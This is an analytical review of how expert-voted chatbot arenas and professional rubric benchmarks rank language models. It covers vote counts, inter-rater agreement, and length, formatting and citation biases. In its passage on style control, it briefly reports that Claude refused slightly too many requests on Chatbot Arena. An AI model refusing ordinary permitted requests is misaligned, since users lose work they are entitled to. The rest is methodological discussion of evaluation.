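The two panels may consist largely of the same people. Both have 105 members, the papers share eight authors, and in six of the eight broad areas the number of voters claiming expertise differs by at most two (for instance, 49 and 50 for robotics). The numbers differ more for machine learning (85 and 74) and symbolic AI (16 and 60), perhaps because the two papers classify reasoning differently. If the panels overlap, the two arenas are not independent samples of expert opinion.

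### How firm MedArena's ranking is

Twelve models make 66 possible pairs, so MedArena has about 24 votes per pair. The table shows its ratings on 1 November 2025, along with general Arena leaderboard scores for the models that appear on both. The general scores come from a copy of the leaderboard on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. The copy includes models released up to late March 2025.

| Model | MedArena rating | 95% interval | General Arena score |
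|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1128 | 1093–1173 | 1380 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 1103 | 1074–1138 | – |
| Perplexity Sonar Large | 1021 | 983–1064 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1007 | 959–1056 | 1354 |
| o3-mini | 992 | 955–1040 | 1305 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 989 | 939–1041 | 1257 |
| o1 | 981 | 934–1033 | 1351 |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 952 | 899–1008 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 865 | 812–921 | 1283 |
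| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 792 | 541–943 | 1271 |

GPT-4o in second place and Sonar in third are the only neighbours in the ranking whose intervals do not overlap. The ranking is therefore a set of tiers, with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and GPT-4o at the top, followed by six models, from Sonar to Llama 3.2 90B, that cannot be told apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is clearly below most of those six, and Gemini 1.5 Flash has too few votes to place.

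Even the gap between second and third place is less certain than it looks. When Wu and colleagues tested each model's win rate against the next, this gap was the only significant difference, with a p-value of 0.047. Under Holm's correction for nine such tests, the p-value would have to be below 0.0056. The two models' intervals would also meet if they were 14% wider, which could happen if votes by the same clinician are correlated. At a correlation of 0.05, about seven votes per clinician would be enough. The average was between four and five, but a few clinicians cast many more, perhaps because MedArena offers a personal ranking of the models to anyone who votes 20 times.

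The abstract lists Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o as the top three models, but the main table omits Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the caption, the table leaves out two models with too few votes. These must be Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5, which MedArena added a month after it opened. Gemini 2.5 Pro's place in the top three is therefore based on a sample too small for the main table. In neurology, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest win rate, it won 8 battles out of 13.

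More votes would help, but MedArena has had trouble attracting them. *MedArena* (2025), an announcement from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reported over 1,200 votes by 23 April 2025, about seven weeks after the launch. The arena collected fewer than 400 more in the next six months. None of the models in the table is current, and an arena that relies on busy professionals to volunteer may never collect enough votes to rank new models before newer ones replace them.

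### Clinicians' ranking and the general ranking

Seven of MedArena's models have a score on the general leaderboard. The two rankings agree on the order of 17 of the 21 pairs, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.62. With seven models, tau would have to reach 0.71 to differ significantly from zero. The dates of the two rankings match fairly well, since MedArena had collected three-quarters of its votes by late April 2025.

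Three of the four reversed pairs are weak evidence that the leaderboards disagree. Two involve o3-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and o1, which are within 11 points of each other on MedArena, and one involves Gemini 1.5 Flash, which has a very wide interval. The fourth pair is Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude was 26 points ahead on the general leaderboard, an expected win rate of 54%, but 124 points behind on MedArena, an expected win rate of 33%. The MedArena gap is larger than its margin of error of about ±75 points.

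The leaderboards also differ in the size of the rating gaps between models, which ranks do not show. On the general leaderboard, o1 was 94 points ahead of Llama 3.3 70B, but on MedArena it was 8 points behind, with a margin of about ±71. A hospital using the general leaderboard to choose between these two models would have expected a clear advantage for o1 that the clinicians did not see.

Arena's Expert leaderboard, which selects demanding prompts, agreed with the clinicians no more often than its general leaderboard did. On 5 November 2025, four days after MedArena's cut-off, Arena gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 1365 on these prompts and Llama 3.3 70B only 1291. Five of MedArena's models appear on the Expert leaderboard, and both leaderboards put six of the ten possible pairs in the same order as the clinicians.

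Claude may owe its higher rating on Arena to questions that no clinician would ask on MedArena, since Arena's voters ask about code, maths and much else. The difference therefore doesn't show that clinicians noticed something about Claude that lay voters missed. Style also plays some part, as Llama's lead over Claude fell from 122 points to 63 when Wu and colleagues adjusted their ratings for length, formatting and citations. A fairer comparison would use Arena's ratings for medical questions alone. Arena has released the full history of its leaderboards in dozens of categories, so researchers could compare the two sites' ratings for any date when Arena had a medical category.

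### How often the experts agree

Each clinician in MedArena judged answers to their own questions. Wu and colleagues report no second judgement of any battle, so it is unknown how often two clinicians would agree. The other three arenas had some battles judged twice.

SciArena checked the consistency of its voters' judgements most thoroughly. It drew 100 battles from each of four disciplines and gave each battle to a second researcher with a closely related background. The two researchers agreed in 82% of the battles, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. Agreement ranged from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare, but with 100 battles per discipline, this difference could be due to chance. When researchers judged their own battles again after at least two weeks, they gave the same verdict 94% of the time.

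Researchers disagreed with their own earlier verdicts in 6% of battles and with a colleague's in 18%. If colleagues held the same opinions and differed only through lapses of attention, they should also disagree in about 6% of battles, so lapses would explain about a third of their disagreements. The rest probably come from lasting differences in what they value, or from the second researcher not knowing why the first had asked the question. Some researchers may have remembered their earlier verdicts, though, in which case lapses explain more than a third.

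SciArena used a weaker check for votes from the public. Three of the paper's authors reviewed 50 votes each. They could not judge 17 of the 150 because they were unfamiliar with the subject. Of the remaining 133, they considered 98 (73.7%) clearly reasonable, 23 (17.3%) debatable and 12 (9.0%) wrong. Given the sample size, the true share of wrong votes could be from 5% to 15%.

The authors assessed votes already cast instead of casting their own, so this audit does not measure agreement. Accepting someone's choice as reasonable is easier than making the same choice independently. If an author voting blind had matched all the reasonable votes, half of the debatable ones and none of the wrong ones, agreement would have been 82%, the same as between two recruited researchers. Those match rates are a guess, but the result suggests that the public votes may be about as good as the recruits'. The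 17 unfamiliar cases are a more serious gap, since voters without the right background are most likely to go wrong on highly specialised questions.

LitReview Arena reports similar agreement, 86.1%, on which review is more useful overall. Agreement was 83.3% on coverage of the literature and 63.9% on structure. On whether citations support the review's claims and on the quality of its suggestions for future research, it was only 55.6% for both. The paper does not give the sample size, but all five figures are multiples of one thirty-sixth, which suggests 36 comparisons or a small multiple of that. With 36, the interval for overall agreement runs from 71% to 94%.

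Agreement was much lower in Ideation Arena, at 56.8% for the overall quality of a proposal and 54% to 57% for novelty, feasibility, significance and specificity. In small pilots with four biologists and four physicists, agreement on overall quality was 54%. If the panel is much the same as LitReview Arena's, these researchers agree far more often about which review is useful than about which idea is promising. That is plausible, because readers can check a review against a literature they know, but nobody yet knows which of two untested ideas will work. Ideation Arena's voters also had to decide without looking anything up.

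Chen, Zhao and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 for overall quality, which would normally indicate fairly good agreement but is hard to reconcile with the 56.8% agreement rate. In their data, 44.4% of verdicts favour the first proposal, 45.0% favour the second and 10.6% are ties, so two random verdicts would match 41% of the time. Given that rate of chance agreement, 56.8% agreement gives an alpha of about 0.27. Treating a tie as halfway between the two proposals can raise alpha to 0.39 at most, if the battles judged twice had the same share of ties as the rest.

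The reported vote counts also appear inconsistent. According to the paper, at least two experts independently reviewed each of 3,888 battles. That would take at least 7,776 votes, but the battle counts on the leaderboard add up to only 6,441, so one of these figures must count something different from what its description suggests. The raw agreement rate is safer to use because agreement in the biology and physics pilots was close to it.

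### Stable rankings from votes that often disagree

Ideation Arena's voters often disagreed, but its ranking hardly changed when Chen, Zhao and colleagues left half of them out. The researchers recalculated the ratings for 200 random halves of the panel, and the resulting rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.980 with the full panel's ranking.

Part of the explanation is that 56.8% understates how often the voters agreed on a winner, because a battle counts as a disagreement when only one of the two experts called it a tie. If ties fell at random, two experts who both picked a winner picked the same one about 70% of the time. Under the independent-error model, each expert would then match the panel's consensus about 81% of the time.

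Each system took part in about 540 battles, so most of the remaining errors cancel out. The ratings were also far apart, ranging from 675 for the lowest-rated system to 1294 for the highest, OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Systems were typically 165 points from the average, while the random error in a rating from half of the votes is roughly 25 points. Errors of that size can only change the order of systems with similar ratings.

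The 0.98 also overstates how well separate groups of voters agree, because the full ranking includes the votes of the half being compared with it. If the rankings from two separate halves of the panel correlate at r, each will correlate with the full ranking at about √((1 + r)/2), so a value of 0.98 corresponds to an r of about 0.92. That is still high, and it is a better estimate of how well one group of about 50 researchers can substitute for another.

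MedArena and Ideation Arena have almost the same number of votes per pair, 24 and 23. Ideation Arena's ranking looks more certain mainly because it compares more systems and they differ more in quality. Where its systems are close, their order is as uncertain as on MedArena. The systems in seventh to eleventh place are within 30 points of each other, and GPT-5.1's 17-point lead over second place is well within the margin of error.

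Larger differences in score are more useful. AI-Researcher, which came second, is an agent that drafts several ideas and develops the best one. It runs on the open model DeepSeek V3.2 and scored 177 points more than that model did alone. The four other agents built on DeepSeek V3.2 all scored lower than the model alone. A research group could reasonably act on these results, although Chen, Zhao and colleagues had switched off the agents' search tools, and some agents might do better with them.

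Halving the panel cannot reveal a bias that both halves share, such as a preference for proposals full of equations. Correcting for proposal length changed the ranking much more than removing half the voters did, and the corrected ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the original. Leaving out one research area at a time gave a correlation of 0.998, but all eight areas belong to computer science.

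The pilots in biology and physics covered only four systems, and both produced the same order as the computer scientists' ranking. Two matches would be very unlikely by chance, but the systems were easy to separate. In the main ranking, GPT-5.1 and AI-Researcher scored well above DeepSeek V3.2, and GPT-4o scored far below all three.

SciArena has more votes than the other three arenas combined, but they are spread over many more models. OpenAI's o3 led in January 2026 with 1151, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 1126 and GPT-5 with 1123. Claude had taken part in only 341 battles, so o3's 25-point lead over it has a margin of error of about ±42 points, and the top three could be in any order. The ratings still separate strong models from weak ones well enough. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was last at 830 after more than 2,000 battles.

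SciArena's ratings for single disciplines are much less reliable than its overall ratings. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1173 in the humanities and social sciences and 1072 in healthcare, but with about 85 battles in each discipline, chance could produce a difference of 100 points. In the paper's text, GPT-5 leads in both natural science and the humanities and social sciences, but in its table o3 leads in the first and Claude Opus 4.1 in the second. A medical researcher would do better to use the overall ranking than the one for healthcare.

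### Human drafts as competitors

Ratings normally compare models only with each other. LitReview Arena adds an outside standard by including literature reviews written by people. Voters compare these with the models' reviews without knowing which is which, and the human-written reviews are rated in the same way as the models.

The human drafts came first on all five criteria. On overall usefulness, the models and agents won only 208 (23.0%) of the 904 matches against them that had a winner. GPT-5.2 had the highest rating of the nine systems, 1449, compared with 1669 for the human drafts. It was only 29 points behind on whether citations support the claims, but the best system trailed by 180 points on structure and 199 on suggestions for future research. Topic-matched experts so considered the best systems of the time clearly worse than a human author, which an arena containing only models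 could not have shown.

The size of the human lead is less certain. The ratings imply that GPT-5.2 should win 22% of its matches against human drafts, and that the nine systems should win about 5% on average. All systems together actually won 23.0%, so unless nearly every match involved GPT-5.2, the gaps between the ratings are too large. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and several experts often judged the same pair of reviews, so the 3,000 judgements provide less information than 3,000 separate battles.

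The human drafts' lead also depends on which systems take part. In a smaller comparison, Zhao, Chen and colleagues added two systems designed for research reports and literature reviews. The better one, Open Deep Research, was only 80 points behind the human drafts, which implies it would win 39% of matches against them. In a biology pilot with eight of the nine original systems, human drafts again scored well above the systems' average ratings.

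Some voters may have recognised the human drafts. The topics came from highly cited surveys, and the organisers assigned them to people who knew the field. If the drafts came from those same surveys, a voter might well have read one before. Voters could also look up papers while judging, and might have found the original that way. Asking voters afterwards whether they had recognised either text would show how much this mattered.

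### No lay voters to compare with

These arenas show what clinicians and researchers prefer, but not whether lay voters would disagree. Wu and colleagues present MedArena as reflecting medical experts' preferences, in contrast to the lay preferences on Chatbot Arena. But they did not ask lay people to judge MedArena's battles, and lay voters might also have given Claude 3.5 Sonnet a low rating on clinicians' questions.

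High agreement among experts also does not show that their votes depended on professional knowledge. SciArena's researchers agreed with each other 82% of the time, but people without their training might have agreed with them just as often. In BioMotion Arena, where professional knowledge made no difference, two experts agreed more than 82% of the time. The four arenas provide no evidence about practising lawyers or accountants, whose work has different standards from a literature review or a clinical question.

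The missing comparison between professionals and outsiders would cost fairly little to make, because SciArena, Ideation Arena and LitReview Arena have already published their professionals' votes. Researchers could show 500 of SciArena's battles to educated people from outside the field, with the same questions, answers and voting buttons. A second researcher matches the original verdict 82% of the time. If the outsiders matched it nearly as often, and their errors did not favour particular models, SciArena could have produced much the same ranking without recruiting researchers.

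## How accuracy, detail, formatting and citations sway a vote

Non-experts' voting mistakes may well favour particular models. Anyone can see that an answer is long, well laid out and full of references, but checking whether it is correct takes knowledge and time. A model whose answers look impressive may therefore win votes that a specialist would have given to its rival.

### Judging what is visible

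Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* that a voter who doesn't know a programming language may have to judge code by its style, and that a voter comparing two answers full of factual statements can easily miss the false one. Omissions can be even harder to notice. If an answer about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril leaves out the risk to the kidneys, it will look complete to anyone who doesn't know about that risk.

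Specialists do not always check what they know to check, as the clinicians' quick votes on MedArena suggest. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), domain experts tried out systems that answer questions about scholarly papers. Most did not check whether citations were accurate, though one went back to the paper to see whether the system had pointed to the right sections. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) treated dense answers with many references as better, however credible or relevant the references were. They also missed contradictions and factual errors because the answers were so dense.

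### How style control works

Style control estimates how much such features affect votes. It adds them to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)).

As before, ξ is a model's strength. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length, and its coefficient γ measures how strongly that difference predicts the vote. For MedArena, Wu and colleagues divide the difference by the total for both answers, then rescale it so that 1 means one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference. For answers of 600 and 400 words, the division gives 200/1,000 = 0.2. If the standard deviation across all battles is 0.2, z is 1.

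Chatbot Arena's coefficient for answer length is 0.25. If two models are equally strong and one model's answer is longer by one standard deviation, the longer answer should win 1/(1 + e^(−0.25)) = 56% of the time. The coefficient equals 43 Elo points (0.25 × 174), more than the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's text leaderboard.

LMSYS introduced a control for length and formatting in *Does style matter?* (2024), after users asked why OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. Applying it changed the ranking. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, based on a reading of some of the battles, noted GPT-4o-mini's distinctive lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused slightly too many requests. Style was therefore only part of the explanation. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added controls for the number of emojis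 and the tone of the answer, from very negative to very positive.

A coefficient does not show that the feature itself won the votes. Longer answers may win because they contain more useful information, and Arena similarly warns that a positive tone may go with a better answer. Style control also does not measure whether an answer is right. If the longer answer about ibuprofen wins, it gets slightly less credit because of its length, whether or not it includes the kidney warning.

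### Length and citations among lay voters and researchers

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how citations sway lay voters. Its arena for models that search the web collected 12,652 votes over seven weeks in spring 2025 and, like Chatbot Arena, was open to everyone. The table compares its coefficients with those from Chatbot Arena and two arenas for professionals.

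| | Chatbot Arena | Search Arena | SciArena | MedArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.25 | 0.334 | 0.141 | 0.118 (not significant) |
| Number of citations | – | 0.209 | 0.039 | 0.113 for having any (not significant) |
| Citations that support the claim | – | 0.29 | 0.155 | – |
| Citations that do not | – | 0.27 (irrelevant only) | −0.154 (irrelevant or contradicting) | – |
| Bold text | – | – | removed | 0.631 |
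| Lists | – | – | removed | −0.399 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that SciArena's voters are less biased towards long answers. The lower coefficient is consistent with that but could have other causes. Because z is measured in standard deviations, each coefficient describes the effect of a typical difference in length on its own platform. SciArena gives both models the same passages and instructions, so their answers may differ less in length than those on Chatbot Arena. If the typical difference is a little over half as large, SciArena's 0.141 and Chatbot Arena's 0.25 represent the same sensitivity to length.

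The preference for long answers also depends on the kind of question. When Search Arena's users wanted to look up a fact, the coefficient for length was only 0.156, less than half its overall value. Changing the question can therefore reduce this preference as much as changing the voters appears to. The kind of question does not fully explain SciArena's low figure, because few of its questions are simple lookups. About a third are requests to explain a concept, and a quarter are about the current state of a field.

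The difference over citations is harder to explain away. Search Arena's users favoured answers with more irrelevant citations (0.27) almost as strongly as answers with more supporting ones. SciArena's voters favoured citations that supported the text and penalised those that did not (−0.154). Miroyan and colleagues based their Search Arena figures on about 800 conversations, and Zhao and colleagues based their SciArena figures on 3,000 votes, which implies margins of error of at least ±0.14 and ±0.07 respectively. The gap between the two results for unhelpful citations is far larger than these margins.

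Still, the two teams measured slightly different things. Zhao and colleagues combined irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, while Miroyan and colleagues kept them apart and found no significant effect for the contradicting ones. Researchers on SciArena see citations to papers in a familiar field, while Search Arena users may see links to any kind of website. Both teams used language models to label the citations, so some labels will be wrong.

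SciArena's voters may also have produced this result without checking the references. An answer that misrepresents its sources probably has other faults, such as a muddled explanation, and the voters may have noticed those instead. Researchers could test this by changing only the citations in an answer and seeing whether the votes change.

Lay users and researchers may also trust different sources. Search Arena's users tended to prefer answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media, and to vote against those that cited Wikipedia. Four researchers who compared SciArena with commercial tools complained that some of those tools cited blogs and news articles. But Search Arena's users sometimes had good reason to vote against Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues read the losing answers and found that Wikipedia was often too broad for the question or out of date for news.

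In a check of 100 Search Arena battles, three expert annotators agreed with the users' votes 68% of the time, excluding ties. Miroyan and colleagues used the check to show that users were not voting at random, but the experts and users still disagreed fairly often.

### What sways professionals

MedArena's clinicians strongly preferred answers with more bold text. The coefficient for bold text, 0.631, is equivalent to 110 rating points, with a 95% interval of about 52 to 175. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival would win 65% of battles between equally strong models. Lists lowered the rating by 69 points. An answer with more of both would gain about 40 points, roughly the gain from extra length on Chatbot Arena.

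It is unclear whether clinicians are less swayed by length than lay voters. MedArena's coefficient for length was not significant, but its interval runs from −0.073 to 0.322, which includes Chatbot Arena's 0.25. The answers clinicians preferred had a median of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. This difference could occur without a significant coefficient if the models clinicians like best also tend to write long answers. Their wins would then raise their estimated strength rather than the length coefficient, unless length also helps predict which of their individual answers win.

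Controlling for style hardly changed the ranking as a whole. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the ratings with and without style control. Near the top, however, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 46 points with style control and went from 20 points ahead of GPT-4o to 17 behind. Neither lead is statistically reliable, so neither version of the ranking is a sound basis for a hospital to choose between the two.

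Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of their votes, about a tenth of the total. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Clinicians may still care at least as much about accuracy, because when both answers seem equally accurate, they have to choose on other grounds. Some of the remarks about detail also concerned medical content. For example, one clinician preferred an answer because its instructions covered the possibility that the patient had psoriasis.

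In other comments, clinicians drew on specialist knowledge. One recognised a structure in a microscope image as typical of Alzheimer's disease and saw that the other model had described a feature that was not there. Another rejected both answers to a question, partly because one model had mistaken brain tissue for liver. A lay voter would have been very unlikely to catch either error. But people who choose to explain a vote may not be typical, and clinicians may explain more often when they have found an obvious mistake.

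Zhao and colleagues looked for similar patterns on SciArena by reading 200 battles between o3 and other leading models, mostly in engineering. They found that o3's answers gave more detail about the papers they cited, used more precise terminology, were more clearly structured and covered more ground. In one example, o3 and Claude Opus 4 both say that the words children use have more meanings on average as the children get older, with a fast rise that later slows. Citing the same paper, Claude puts the slowdown at about 31 months and o3 at about 32. Zhao and colleagues praise o3's extra detail but do not mention the discrepancy. It may be due to rounding, but it shows how easily even a researcher can admire a precise answer without checking the number.

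### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can measure how often voters miss errors by planting errors in answers. Arena votes cannot show this, because nobody has marked the errors in most arena answers. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions. The versions differed in length, factual errors and quality of English, and Wu and Aji edited them where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. For a question about coping with stress, a version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

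The crowd was 377 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had to wait 20 seconds before voting. The 20 "experts" held master's degrees from English-speaking countries but were not specialists in the subjects. Wu and Aji had chosen questions that needed no expertise. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1 also judged the answers. The table shows some of the Elo ratings.

| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
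|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Grammatical errors, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

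The crowd rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, while the experts rated them 137 points below. Averaged over all the versions, halving an answer's length lowered its rating by 93 points with the crowd and 154 with the experts. Major errors lowered it by about 50 points with the crowd and 234 with the experts. The crowd reacted 60% as strongly as the experts to length, but only about a fifth as strongly to major errors. Carelessness by the crowd would shrink all of its rating gaps, but it would not change which fault lowered ratings more.

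Individual expert ratings are imprecise because the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, spread across twelve versions. The standard error of the gap between two versions' ratings is roughly 80 points. The experts' apparent preference for a long answer with one minor error over a short correct one could therefore be due to chance, but they clearly disliked major errors.

Wu and Aji then asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. Even when judging only accuracy, the crowd rated short answers with several major errors (955) almost as high as short correct ones (963). The crowd therefore mostly failed to notice the errors, or did not try to find them, as well as valuing length above accuracy. The experts recognised factual errors better, though not perfectly.

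In a later test, Findeis and colleagues found that non-experts usually preferred the more accurate of two similar answers. They had GPT-4o-mini write two similar answers to each of 100 factual questions, then put one to three wrong names, numbers or dates into one answer without changing its style. Three annotators judged every pair. They called a tie 18% of the time and chose the more accurate answer in 77% of the remaining cases. If a tie counts as half a win, the accurate answer won 72% of the time. By comparison, the crowd's ratings in Wu and Aji's experiment imply a win rate of only 59% for correct answers over equally long ones with several major errors.

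The annotators may have been more careful than Wu and Aji's crowd, but the pairs may also have made the errors easier to find. Findeis and colleagues' two answers covered much the same ground, so a reader could notice where they contradicted each other. In their example about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, one answer gives the tower nine storeys and the other eight, so a voter who notices the difference knows to look up the number. Comparing the answers would not help a voter find an error that both share or a warning that both omit.

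In a rough comparison, whether extra length can make up for errors depends on which of the two experiments is used. On Search Arena, one standard deviation of extra length adds about 58 points. Major errors lowered an answer's score by 66 points with Wu and Aji's crowd, so that much extra length would almost make up for them. With Findeis and colleagues' annotators, one to three planted errors lowered it by the equivalent of 164 points, so an accurate answer would usually still beat a longer one with errors.

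Neither experiment had specialists judge answers in their own field, where errors would be harder for outsiders to find. Researchers could test this directly by planting errors in answers to clinicians' or lawyers' questions and showing them to both professionals and lay voters. Making the wrong answer longer and better formatted in half of the pairs would show whether style hides errors from professionals too.

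### Voters who become harder to please

Voters on Chatbot Arena also became more likely over time to reject both answers from the same unchanged models. A change in who was voting does not explain this, because among voters whom Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. Newcomers became harsher too, with the share of first votes that rejected both answers rising by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived. Harder questions appear to explain little of the trend, since most of it remained after controlling for the content and difficulty of the prompts.

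Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether voters expected more from answers or examined them more closely. Closer examination would bring votes nearer to expert judgement, because voters would catch more errors. But if the stronger model in a pair makes fewer errors, its share of the votes that named a winner should then have grown. That share stayed flat over seven months in 2024, with a margin of about two points either way. Higher expectations therefore seem more likely, although voters who found faults in both answers may have rejected both instead of picking the better one.

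The data end in August 2024, so they don't show how strict Arena's voters are now. The coefficients for length and citations could also have changed since researchers estimated them. Chen and colleagues' data include the length of every answer, so researchers could calculate the length coefficient for each month and see whether voters became less impressed by long answers as they became stricter.

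### When presentation is part of quality

In some professional tasks, clarity and detail are part of good work, so a vote for them is not a mistake. Findeis and colleagues point out that someone who judges only factual correctness may miss other qualities of an excellent answer, such as readability. When clinicians on MedArena asked for help in communicating with patients, 60% of the reasons they gave for their votes concerned presentation and clarity. Those qualities matter here because even a correct letter fails if the patient cannot understand it. For clinical documentation, 75% of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and a doctor can see at a glance whether a template for a patient's notes lacks a section.

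The reply is convincing in these cases because the voter can judge the quality directly. It is much weaker when the voter treats a visible feature as a sign of something they have not checked. Ten references are useful if they support the answer, but a voter who has not looked at them should not count them in its favour. An exact dose is more helpful than a vague one only if it is right. If it is wrong, the vague answer is safer because it leaves the reader to look up the dose.

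Even where presentation matters, it is often a poor reason to choose one model over another. A hospital can tell any model to put the key points in bold or to avoid lists, much as SciArena tells its models to write plain text, but it cannot make a model more knowledgeable with an instruction. Ratings with style control are therefore the better guide for formatting. But a rating that also corrects for length may take away credit for details that a clinician was right to reward, because asking a model for a longer answer will not necessarily make it mention the patient's psoriasis.

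## Arena ratings compared with experts' scores on professional tasks

Instead of voting in an arena, experts can write a rubric or grade finished work as they would a colleague's, then compare the resulting ranking with Arena's. A grader with a checklist should be less swayed by bold text than an arena voter. In most of these benchmarks, however, a language model applies the checklist, so the experts often wrote the criteria but did not do the grading.

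### Four benchmarks and their graders

*XpertBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 1,346 tasks compiled for ByteDance, the Chinese company that makes the Doubao models. The tasks cover finance, law, education, engineering, the humanities, computer science and health, with only 75 in health. Practitioners and researchers with at least three years' experience based the tasks on their own work. In one task, a credit analyst has to compare the order books, margins and cash flow of two American defence companies.

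The experts also supplied reference answers, and Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro used these to draft a rubric. Experts then rewrote the rubric and weighted each criterion from 1 to 10, and another expert reviewed it. For the published ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro marked answers to a subset of 245 tasks. To show it how strict to be, ByteDance gave it GPT-5's answer to each task, with the experts' marks and reasons.

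*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) relied more on people. Its 38 annotators, from physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, wrote 80 tasks and their rubrics without help from language models, spending 10 to 20 hours on each task. They then judged whether answers by o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 met each criterion, producing 7,347 verdicts. When two other annotators with the same expertise re-marked 1,127 of these, agreement was very high (kappa 0.91). For other models, a language model applies the experts' rubrics. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored highest, at 65.9%.

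In OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks. The tasks call for documents, spreadsheets, slides and other finished products. For the main results, which use no rubric, other professionals from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's on 220 of the tasks, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average, far longer than a typical MedArena vote. The graders could sometimes guess which model had done the work, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

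*AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, November 2026), the most recent of the four, uses 230 questions, 189 of them in Chinese, taken from real requests to financial assistants. A DeepSeek model wrote the rubrics and marked the answers, while senior financial experts checked samples of its work. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether automated scoring can reproduce experts' opinions.

| | XpertBench | ProfBench | GDPval | AgenticFinBench |
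|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks used to rank models | 245 | 80 | 220 | 230 |
| Who wrote the criteria | Experts, from a model's draft | Experts | No rubric | A language model |
| Who graded | A language model | Experts for three models, a language model for the rest | Experts | Language models |
| Expert-expert agreement on criteria | Not reported | Kappa of 0.91 | – | About 86%, kappa of 0.7 |
| Expert-expert agreement on the better answer | Not reported | Not reported | 71% | 71% |

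Experts agree much more often about whether an answer meets a criterion than about which of two answers is better. Rubric scores are therefore consistent, but the answer with the higher score may not be the one an expert would prefer.

### XpertBench and Arena in April 2026

Nine models with XpertBench scores were in Arena's top 40 on 8 April 2026, a list that the bank MUFG reproduced in *Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026). CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a copy of the leaderboard from March, gives ratings for eight of the nine.

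| Model | XpertBench score | Arena rank, 8 April | Arena rating, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 66.2% | 1 | 1502 |
| GPT-5.4 (high) | 64.8% | 6 | 1485 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | 64.5% | 18 | 1462 |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 61.0% | 40 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.1% | 3 | 1493 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.4% | 5 | 1486 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 10 | 1475 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 46.0% | 26 | 1453 |
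| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.2% | 32 | 1448 |

The two rankings agree on the best model and on the order of 26 of the 36 pairs of models, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.44 and a Spearman's rho of 0.48. With nine models, they would have to agree on at least 28 pairs for tau to differ significantly from zero. An approximate 95% interval for rho runs from −0.3 to 0.9, so the results are compatible with anything from no relationship to a very close one.

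Adding older models narrows the interval without changing the estimate much. Four more XpertBench models were outside Arena's top 40 in April, so their order here comes from Arena's leaderboard of 22 November 2026. That is a reasonable guide to their order in April, because the models have not changed. With all thirteen models, the rankings agree on 57 of 78 pairs. Tau is 0.46 and rho is 0.57, with an interval from about 0 to 0.85. The relationship is now just significant, but still much weaker than one would expect between two measures of the same thing. For comparison, when Zhou and colleagues had a second language model apply AgenticFinBench's rubrics, its ranking had a tau of 0.89 with the first grader's ranking.

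Nine of the ten reversed pairs consist of a Google Gemini model that ranks above an OpenAI or ByteDance model on Arena and below it on XpertBench. Both rankings put the four Gemini models in the same order, and they differ on only one pair among the other five models. Noise explains some of the reversals. GPT-5.4 was one point behind Gemini 3 Pro on Arena and eight behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, both within the margin of error. But Gemini 3.1 Pro led Doubao 2.0 Pro by 31 points on Arena and trailed it by more than nine percentage points on XpertBench.

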